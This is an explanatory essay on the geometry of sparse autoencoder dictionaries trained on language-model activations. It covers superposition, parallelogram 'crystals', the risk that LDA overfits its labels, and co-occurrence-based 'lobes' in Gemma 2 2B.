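# The large-scale structure of sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries

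## What is a feature dictionary, and what does its geometry mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE approximates each internal state of the larger network as a weighted sum of a few directions, which it picks from a fixed set of thousands or millions called its dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for one concept the language model uses, such as a city, a bug in code or the French language.

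A dictionary is also a set of points in a high-dimensional space. Few researchers had studied it that way before *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) examined how the points are arranged relative to one another. The paper reports structure at every scale it examined, and says it does not explain why that structure forms. The structure could come from the text, from what the language model learned, or from the procedure that fits the dictionary. To tell these apart, we need to know something about how a dictionary is made and what it would look like without any structure.

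### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model that Li and colleagues studied, has 26 layers, and its main activation vector has 2,304 entries. This vector sits in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, so it is an obvious place to look for what the model has computed so far.

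The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would change the coordinates without changing the model's behavior. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it makes sense to look for concepts in directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property of the input that the model represents) has its own direction, its strength is a distance along that direction, and the activation vector is the sum over the features present. Li and colleagues add sparsity to the hypothesis, meaning that only a small share of all possible features is present at once.

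Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate what the addition means in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They ran an image network on a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures approximated the vector for the third. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels.

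A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which features have directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions in this way. For any fixed tolerance, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that the drawback is interference, because a readout along one feature's direction also picks up every overlapping feature present on the same input. If features are sparse, few others are present at once, and a nonlinear readout can suppress the small spillover, though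 it also slightly shrinks the true values.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes features hard to find, because no single neuron or coordinate corresponds to one. The SAE tries to undo it. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes a much longer code $f(x)$ with $m$ entries. Its decoder then rebuilds $x$ from the code:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

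Each entry of the code is a *latent*. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves the rest positive. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and the number of latents $m$ is its width. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

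$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, where $S$ measures how much of the code is in use and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Neither term explicitly includes the angle between two decoder vectors, so any geometry in the dictionary is a by-product of minimizing the two terms.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and penalises the sum of the remaining ones (the L1 penalty). *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, used this design and established the method for language models. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries and sets all others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns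 a threshold for each latent and zeroes whatever falls below it. The version by Lieberum and colleagues is also trained with a penalty on the number of active latents. A dictionary's L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

The encoder has to produce thousands more numbers than it receives. Sparsity makes this possible, because far fewer codes fit a given activation vector when only a few entries can be nonzero. Finding the best sparse code exactly is still computationally intractable in general, and an SAE does not attempt it. Bricken and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because an SAE's encoder has about the same power as one of the language model's own layers, while a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations.

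Decoder vectors usually have length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that otherwise, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty can shrink a latent's activation and lengthen its decoder vector to compensate, which lowers the loss without making the SAE any sparser. They prevented this by including the vector's length in the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues instead rescaled every decoder vector to length one after each training step. With either method, decoder vectors are best compared by direction, so a dictionary can be treated as points on the surface of a sphere.

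A latent is only an estimate of a feature, and it can be a poor one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries may miss up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of latents never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. These dead latents still have decoder vectors, so they count as points in the cloud unless someone removes them.

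Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE's latents match the true feature directions, so a pattern among latents may not be a pattern among the model's features.

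### Gemma Scope

Li and colleagues could study many dictionaries because Google DeepMind had released a large collection of them. Gemma Scope, which Lieberum and colleagues published in August 2024, contains JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions at different sparsity levels are included. Each SAE has between 16,384 ($2^{14}$) and about a million ($2^{20}$) latents. Training the collection took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which is more than most academic groups have available. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

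To study groups of latents, Li and colleagues used an SAE on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 41, which means that about one latent in 400 is active on an average token.

### Two ways to compare latents

Take two latents from such a dictionary. One way to ask whether they are related is to compare their directions. The cosine similarity of two decoder vectors is

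$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

which for vectors of length one is just the dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The other way is to compare their use: run a large amount of text through the model, record where each latent fires, and count how often the two fire together, on the same token or within the same block of text. That is their co-occurrence, for which several measures exist.

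Two latents can fire together without having similar decoder vectors. A latent's decoder vector determines what it adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder and the text determine when it fires. A latent for German and a latent for recipes would fire together throughout a German cookbook, but the definition of an SAE doesn't require their decoder vectors to be similar.

Conversely, latents that rarely fire on the same token can lie close together in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found several latents for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One fired mainly on the letters in such strings and another mainly on the digits, yet both raised the probability of largely the same next tokens, and the base64 latents lay close together. Whether the two count as co-occurring depends on the window, since they constantly fire within the same paragraph.

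The same paper also matched latents across two one-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. One pair's activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on next-token probabilities were negatively correlated. Both latents responded to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and both predicted the full stop that comes after it. The negative correlation came from the rest of the vocabulary, where both had small effects that looked like noise. Comparing whole vectors includes this noise, so a low similarity between two latents does not show that they have different functions.

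### What no structure looks like

Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions would almost never have a cosine as high as 0.3, because the cosines of random pairs average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, which would be unremarkable between two arrows drawn on paper.

If we choose the coordinate axes so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ coordinates add up to one and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/n$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 2{,}304$, the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021, and roughly two thirds of random pairs lie within 1.2 degrees of a right angle.

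A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so some will be unusually close by chance. In a sample that large from a bell curve, the top value is between five and six standard deviations above the mean. The closest pair in a random dictionary would thus have a cosine of about 0.12, and a typical latent would have a cosine of about 0.08 with its nearest neighbour. The example's cosine of 0.3 is more than fourteen standard deviations above the mean.

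With these same numbers, superposition is workable because few latents are active at once. Suppose 41 latents are active with equal strength and we read off one of them with a dot product. The other 40 contribute random errors of size 1/48, which combine to $\sqrt{40}/48$, about 13% of the signal. If all 16,384 were active, the error would be more than two and a half times as large as the signal.

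A Gemma Scope dictionary also starts from this baseline. Lieberum and colleagues initialised the decoder vectors at random and scaled them to length one, so departures from the random pattern arise during training. Comparing a trained dictionary with the baseline doesn't show which part of training caused them. Every direction is also equally likely in the baseline, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. A stricter comparison would draw random vectors with the same imbalance.

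### Spread out or side by side

The first theory of superposition predicted that features would be spread far apart. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. Each pair of features that was not perpendicular added to the loss roughly in proportion to the square of their dot product, although the network's nonlinearity removed some of this penalty. For equally important features, minimising this loss resembles the Thomson problem, in which charges that repel each other settle as far apart as they can on a sphere. With five features in two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles, when features were dense. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

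In a real dictionary, it would be hard to tell maximally spread vectors from randomly placed ones by their average cosine alone. For 16,384 unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least about 0.019, and random placement gives 0.021. The difference would show in the largest cosines, since well-spread vectors have no close neighbours.

Latents in trained dictionaries do have close neighbours. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same model and found that latents with similar meanings had small angles between their decoder vectors. The smallest dictionary had one base64 latent, the next had three, and the largest had many more. In Anthropic's plain-language account of the later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's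 *Vertigo*.

This refutes the expectation that a dictionary is an evenly spread cloud with no structure, but it damages the theory less than it might seem. The pentagon came from features that occurred independently of one another, which features of real text do not. Elhage and colleagues had already tried features that always appear together, and found that their networks set such features at right angles if there was room and otherwise side by side, where overlap between them can do less harm. They also warned that the neat shapes might be partly peculiar to their toy setting. Bricken and colleagues proposed another reason for features to lie close together, which the toy models had left out. Features with similar meanings should have similar effects on the model's output, and should therefore have similar directions. They concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured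 than in the toy ones.

Li and colleagues looked for structure at three scales, which they playfully and loosely named "atom," "brain" and "galaxy." At the atom scale, they compared differences between pairs of vectors to see, for example, whether the step from Austria to Vienna matches the step from Switzerland to Bern. They call four vectors that line up this way a crystal. At the brain scale, they grouped latents into "lobes" by co-occurrence alone, then tested whether the members of a lobe are also close together in space. At the galaxy scale, they measured how far the whole cloud of vectors extends along each of its principal axes and compared it with the round cloud that random draws would produce.

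## Do related concepts form parallelograms?

The smallest structure that Li and colleagues looked for needs only four vectors. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the vectors for man, woman, king and queen. If the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen,

$$b - a \approx d - c,$$

the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Rearranging gives $c - a \approx d - b$, so the same figure contains a second relation, in which the step from man to king equals the step from woman to queen. A trapezoid is a looser figure: $b - a$ and $d - c$ have to be parallel but can differ in length. With Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, the two steps from country to capital are parallel, while the step from Austria to Switzerland need not resemble the step from Vienna to Bern. Both figures count as crystals.

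Parallelograms first attracted attention in word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) explains them by treating a word's vector as a sum of parts. If king is roughly royal + male + human, man is roughly male + human, and woman is roughly female + human, then king − man + woman is roughly royal + female + human, which is queen. Any four words related in this way form a parallelogram, as long as each part has the same vector in every word.

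Models can also represent a relation without any parallelogram, so a search that finds none doesn't show that the model lacks the relation. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four people who differ in two features, whether they are writers and whether they are published. If a representation allows exact recovery of both features and uses as few dimensions as possible, the four vectors must form a parallelogram. With one more dimension, the vectors can be linearly independent, and both features remain recoverable. Instead of adding a fixed vector, *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) used a rotation and reflection that maps man to woman and king to queen. This solved analogies almost as accurately as adding a vector, and a general linear map did better than either.

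Li and colleagues call the differences $b - a$ and $c - a$ function vectors, a term from research on how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers extract a function vector from a model's activations while it processes a few examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. Adding the vector to the activations in a new context makes the model perform the same task. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes a vector that one layer of a model adds while producing the answer "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in a nonsense context that contained a representation of China raised the probability of the right capital. Showing that the difference between two words' vectors has such an effect would require adding it to the model and checking the output. Li and colleagues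 took their word pairs from the function-vector dataset, but their evidence for crystals is purely geometric.

### The search among decoder vectors

The search starts by computing the difference between every pair of vectors. It leaves these differences unscaled when looking for parallelograms, or scales them all to length one when looking for trapezoids. It then groups them with K-means, an algorithm that places K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members and repeats the last two steps. If a relation has its own direction, its differences should gather in one cluster, and any two members of the cluster give a crystal.

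Li and colleagues applied this to the decoder vectors of Gemma 2 2B's SAEs and found "mostly noise". They give no count of crystals, no score for the clusters and no example of a clean crystal made of decoder vectors. The clean parallelograms and trapezoids in their figure come from Gemma's own activations, after further processing. They write in the abstract that the small-scale structure of the "concept universe" contains crystals, which a reader could easily take as a result about dictionaries.

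K-means may also have been a poor tool for finding crystals. If three unrelated decoder vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the differences $b - a$ and $c - a$ both have length about $\sqrt{2}$, and their dot product is about 1. Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though they share only a starting point. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each latent is the starting point of 16,383 differences, all at about 60 degrees to one another. K-means can fill a cluster with differences that start at a single latent, even in a random dictionary. Differences that express a relation would have to be more alike than that to stand out. Li and colleagues do not describe what their noise consisted of, so we can't tell whether this happened.

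### Word length and other distractors

Li and colleagues examined the activations in Gemma's early layers to find out what had gone wrong. Many SAE latents in these layers respond to a single token, and their decoder vectors are often close to the model's activations for that token. If those activations do not form parallelograms, the decoder vectors are unlikely to form them either.

The researchers ran known word pairs through the model and found that the candidate quadruplets were typically far from being parallelograms or trapezoids. They attribute this to "distractor features", which are properties unrelated to meaning. At layer 0, the word-pair differences varied most along a direction that mainly measured length. A pair's position along it rose roughly linearly with the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. This can keep countries and capitals from forming a trapezoid.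 Vienna is one letter shorter than Austria, while Bern is seven letters shorter than Switzerland, so the steps from country to capital diverge even if the part of each that encodes the relationship is identical. The researchers found no interpretation for other distractors.

They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method for finding directions that separate labelled groups. Each word pair $i$ has a difference vector $\delta_i$, labelled with the pair's relation, such as country to capital.

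1. Compute the mean difference $\mu_r$ for each relation $r$ and the overall mean $\mu$.
2. Measure how much the pairs vary within each relation, and how much the relations' means vary around the overall mean:

$$S_W = \sum_r \sum_{i \in r} (\delta_i - \mu_r)(\delta_i - \mu_r)^\top, \qquad S_B = \sum_r N_r\,(\mu_r - \mu)(\mu_r - \mu)^\top$$

where $N_r$ is the number of pairs in relation $r$.

3. Find the directions $w$ with the largest ratio of variation between relations to variation within them:

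$$\frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

4. Keep the few best directions and project all the vectors onto them.

LDA discards word length because it varies a lot within the country-to-capital relation. After the projection, the differences formed visibly tighter clusters, one for each relation, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern formed a recognisable trapezoid. Li and colleagues concluded that distractor features can hide crystals.

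Li and colleagues measured the quality of the clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, let $p$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $q$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is $(q - p)/\max(p, q)$, which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones. For several layers, they plotted the score against the number of dimensions that LDA kept. The relations were easier to separate in the middle layers, such as layer 12, than in the early ones. They attribute this to the model beginning to develop a concept-level understanding of its input in the middle layers.

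### Could the projection have created the crystals?

LDA uses the relation labels to choose its directions, and the resulting clusters are then scored against those same labels. With few word pairs and many dimensions, it can separate the pairs even when the labels are random. Suppose we sort 1,000 word pairs in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions at random into ten "relations" of 100 pairs each. The pairs vary around their ten group means in at most 990 dimensions, but they vary around the overall mean in 999. That leaves nine dimensions in which all the pairs in a group land on the same point while the groups stay apart. The random relations would get a perfect silhouette score of 1 when projected onto those nine dimensions. With more pairs than dimensions, the groups no longer collapse to points, but LDA still finds some separation by chance until the pairs greatly outnumber the dimensions.

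Two simple checks for this are fitting LDA on some of the word pairs to see whether the rest fall in the right clusters, and shuffling the labels, refitting and comparing the scores. Li and colleagues report neither for their crystals, although they ran similar checks on their lobes, the groups of latents that fire together. The differences between layers are mild evidence that LDA was not just fitting noise, since random labels in the extreme case above would separate perfectly at every layer. But we can't tell from them how much of the improvement would hold on new pairs.

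A stricter test would leave out an entire relation when fitting the projection. If word length is a distractor for word relations in general, a projection fitted on capitals and antonyms should also straighten the parallelograms for past tenses. If the projection only helps with the relations used to fit it, LDA has found directions that separate those relations, which is a weaker result than removing distractors from the whole space.

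A similar control cast doubt on related work. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) represents categories such as animals as polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles and pyramids, and links hierarchies of concepts to right angles between vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and found the same polytopes and right angles. It found them again for real animal categories after replacing the model's trained output vectors with random ones. These results don't refute the trapezoids of Li and colleagues, which are a different figure from different data. But the procedure also rescaled the space and estimated concept directions with LDA, and it produced the same geometry for meaningless categories. The crystals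 therefore need a test with shuffled labels.

### Which angles count

LDA also changes what it means for two vectors to be parallel. If the columns of a matrix $W$ are the directions that LDA keeps, the dot product of two vectors $u$ and $v$ after the projection is

$$(W^\top u)^\top (W^\top v) = u^\top W W^\top v$$

An inner product defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. When $WW^\top$ is the identity matrix, the inner product is the ordinary dot product. Any other choice of $WW^\top$ gives a different inner product.

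The ordinary rule for measuring angles may not be the right one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that training does not single it out, at least at the model's output. A language model represents the context as a vector $\lambda$ and each possible next word $y$ as a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the word's probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top \gamma(y))$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma(y)$ with $A\gamma(y)$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities the same, because the two changes cancel in the product, but it can completely change the angles between the word vectors. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor one set of angles over another.

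They proposed choosing the inner product by meaning instead. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, like language and gender in king, queen, *roi* and *reine*. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two such concepts perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) estimates it by rescaling the word vectors with $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance over the vocabulary. The inner product is then $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, so directions in which the vocabulary varies a lot count for less. LDA similarly gives less weight to directions that vary a lot *within* relations. Unlike LDA, the causal inner product needs no relation labels, so it cannot overfit them.

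However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this rescaling makes almost everything nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. In its tests, words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Researchers have not settled whether or how to rescale, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

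The choice of inner product matters less for crystals than this suggests. If $b - a$ equals $d - c$ exactly, then $A(b - a)$ equals $A(d - c)$ for every matrix $A$, so an exact crystal stays exact under any change of inner product. The change can only affect how good an approximate crystal looks. Projection is riskier because it discards dimensions, which can turn four unrelated points into a parallelogram. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) includes an extreme case, in which the embedding has too few dimensions to represent gender. Man and woman then have the same vector, as do king and queen, so queen − woman + man = king holds even though the embedding contains no gender relation.

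The choice of inner product also affects SAE training. The reconstruction error uses ordinary Euclidean distance, so stretching the activations before training would change which errors are penalized most, and the resulting dictionary would not just be a stretched copy of the original.

### Latents for words and latents for parts

Suppose that the model does have perfect parallelograms, and that an SAE reconstructs its activations perfectly. The dictionary may still contain none. Let $h$, $m$, $f$ and $r$ be perpendicular vectors of length one for human, male, female and royal, and let the model's activations be

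$$\text{man} = h + m, \quad \text{woman} = h + f, \quad \text{king} = h + m + r, \quad \text{queen} = h + f + r$$

Both woman − man and queen − king equal $f - m$, so the activations form an exact parallelogram.

One dictionary could have a latent for each part and reconstruct all four activations, with three active latents for "queen" and two for "man". Its decoder vectors would be $h$, $m$, $f$ and $r$, which are perpendicular to each other and so cannot form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. For example, the step from male to female is perpendicular to the step from human to royal. The parallelogram exists only among sums of decoder vectors, which the search does not include.

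Another dictionary could have a latent for each word. It would also be perfect, and because only one latent is active at a time, a training procedure that rewards sparsity may be more likely to produce it. This dictionary does contain a crystal, but scaling the decoder vectors to length one distorts it. The step from man to woman now has length 1, while the parallel step from king to queen has length 0.82. The other two sides are about 17 degrees from parallel, so the parallelogram in the activations has become a trapezoid. Four vectors of length one can form an exact parallelogram only if it is a rectangle, because four points on a sphere that lie in one plane also lie on a circle. It therefore makes more sense to look for trapezoids in a normalised dictionary.

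The number of crystals in a dictionary depends on how the SAE divides words into parts, even if the model stays the same. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) describes an SAE designed to separate the parts. It has a latent for a broad concept such as "dog", with a small SAE attached for breeds, and it represents "corgi" as the vector for dog plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. Trained on 1 billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B, this SAE reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary TopK SAE. If it separated the parts completely, no single decoder vector would stand for "corgi", and a search for crystals among whole concepts would find none.

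Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested for parallelograms in representations of sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. In their account, each word contributes the product of a vector for its identity (the filler) and a vector for its grammatical position (the role). Changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" should therefore add the same vector whatever the other words are. In ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence embeddings, the difference vectors for the same change had an average cosine similarity of 0.89. They also tested analogies between short digit sequences in small recurrent networks, where the nearest vector was the right answer 99.2% of the time. Earlier tests of word analogies usually excluded the three inputs from the possible answers, which makes the test easier,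 but Zhang and McCoy included them.

When Zhang and McCoy construct SAEs from their theory, they give the dictionary one latent for each word in each position. Actor-as-subject, linguist-as-subject, actor-as-object and linguist-as-object are then four separate latents. The step from actor to linguist is the difference between the two word vectors, multiplied by the subject vector for the first pair and by the object vector for the second. Leaving aside the linear map that carries these products into the model's activations, the cosine between the two steps equals the cosine between the subject and object vectors. If those vectors are perpendicular, the steps are too, so the four latents don't form a parallelogram even though the sentences do.

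### Taking latents apart

Decoder vectors may themselves be sums of parts. To test this, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained an SAE on the decoder vectors of another SAE and called the result a meta-SAE. The original SAE had 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The meta-SAE represented each decoder vector with an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

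A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test whether such breakdowns were meaningful, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a much smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from a smaller SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

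This is indirect evidence for crystals, which form when vectors share parts. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a narrow dictionary has separate latents for three colours and three shapes, while a wide one has nine latents for the combinations. If each of the nine vectors is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, then blue square − red square equals blue circle − red circle. Distractors also seem to be present in the dictionary itself, since one part of the Einstein latent concerns spelling and one part of a rugby latent is for words starting with R.

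But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the unexplained part could badly distort any parallelogram. Suppose that 55% of each decoder vector's squared length comes from four equally strong, perpendicular parts, and the other 45% is unique to that latent. Take two pairs of latents, where the members of each pair differ by the same swap of one part. The swap contributes 0.275 to the squared length of each difference and the unique remainders contribute 0.9, so the cosine between the two differences is 0.275/(0.275 + 0.9), or about 0.23. Unrelated differences would have a cosine of around 0.02, so a targeted comparison of known latents could easily detect the relation. But differences that merely start at the same latent have a much higher cosine, 0.5, so K-means over all pairs could return mostly noise even if the dictionary were full of such relations.

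## Do features that fire together point in similar directions?

A crystal involves only four vectors, so a little noise in each can hide it. Patterns shared by thousands of latents are easier to detect because the noise averages out, and Li and colleagues compared groups of that size at their second scale. The idea comes from neuroscience, where neurons with similar functions tend to lie close together in animal brains, as in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. In a dictionary, a latent's function corresponds to the text on which it fires, and its location corresponds to its decoder vector. Earlier researchers had mapped dictionaries and noticed neighbourhoods of related latents, but Li and colleagues wanted to measure how closely a latent's location is related to the text on which it fires.

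Because they formed the lobes from co-occurrence alone, the grouping step could not build in a match with the decoder vectors.

### Counting co-occurrence

Li and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large public collection of text that includes code, scientific papers and chat logs. From each document they took one passage of at most 1,024 tokens and cut it into blocks of 256, which gave up to 200,000 blocks. In their layer 12 SAE of 16,384 latents, they counted a latent as firing if its activation was above 1, and two latents as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block.

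The block length determines what kind of relation the count can detect. In Python code, a latent for import statements and a latent for closing brackets never fire on the same token but often fire within the same 256 tokens. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom instead counted co-occurrence on single tokens, using SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and found much smaller groups, such as one for the months of the year.

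They also ignored special tokens, because much of the strongest co-occurrence in Gemma came from a special marker at the start of each text. Li and colleagues do not mention doing this, so the marker may have affected the lobes. If their passages began with it, all the latents that respond to it would fire together in at least a quarter of the blocks, whatever the text was about.

### Five measures of affinity

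A raw count of shared blocks would mostly show which latents fire often. Li and colleagues therefore tried five measures that adjust for frequency in different ways. Suppose latent $i$ fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks and latent $j$ fires in 80. Both fire in $n_{11} = 40$ blocks, only $i$ in $n_{10} = 60$, only $j$ in $n_{01} = 40$, and neither in $n_{00} = 860$. The last two columns show each measure's value if the latents shared only the 8 blocks expected by chance, and if they shared none.

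| Measure | Formula | 40 shared | 8 shared | 0 shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi | $\dfrac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$ | 0.39 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Jaccard | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$ | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dice | $\dfrac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}}$ | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Overlap | $\dfrac{n_{11}}{\min(n_{11}+n_{10},\; n_{11}+n_{01})}$ | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
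| Simple matching | $\dfrac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}+n_{00}}$ | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two lists of zeros and ones, and it is the only one of the five that is always zero when the latents are independent. Jaccard and Dice ignore the blocks in which neither latent fires. The two measures always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard value. The overlap coefficient divides by the count of the rarer latent, so a latent that fires in every block has an overlap of 1 with every other latent. Some latents do fire very often, and Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard partly to keep them from distorting the comparison.

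Simple matching is high for any two rare latents because it counts the blocks in which neither fires as agreement. Two latents that each fire in 10 of the 1,000 blocks, and never in the same one, agree on 980 blocks and score 0.98. That is higher than the 0.90 for $i$ and $j$, which fire together five times as often as chance would predict. Grouping latents by simple matching can therefore sort them by rarity.

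### From affinities to lobes

The affinities form a matrix $A$ with 16,384 rows and columns, which we can picture as a network with links of different strengths. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide this network into $k$ groups so that strong links stay inside groups. Minimising the total strength of the cut links would often just split off a single weakly connected latent, so the method looks for a cut whose total strength is small relative to each group's total link strength.

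Finding the best such cut is computationally intractable, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem first. It gives each latent $i$ a number $y_i$ and tries to give strongly linked latents similar numbers, by minimising

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2}{\sum_i g_i\, y_i^2}, \qquad g_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$$

Assigning the same number to every latent would make the numerator zero, so the method uses solutions other than this trivial one. These solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from $A$, and a computer can find them efficiently. For $k$ groups, each latent gets $k$ numbers, one from each of $k$ eigenvectors, and K-means groups the latents by these numbers.

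The researcher chooses $k$, and the algorithm returns $k$ groups even if the latents do not fall naturally into groups. It also favours groups of similar weight, so we should not read much into the roughly equal sizes of the first two lobes. The standard method assumes that affinities are never negative, but phi can be negative, and Li and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this.

### What the lobes contain

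With $k = 2$, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English-language documents. With $k = 3$, the English lobe mostly split into one part for dialogue and short text, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and another for scientific papers. All five affinity measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics.

To label the lobes, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model. For each block, they recorded which lobe had the highest proportion of its latents firing. Using the proportion keeps a lobe from ranking first just because it is large. Each document is labeled with the part of The Pile it came from, so they could calculate how often each lobe ranked first for each document type.

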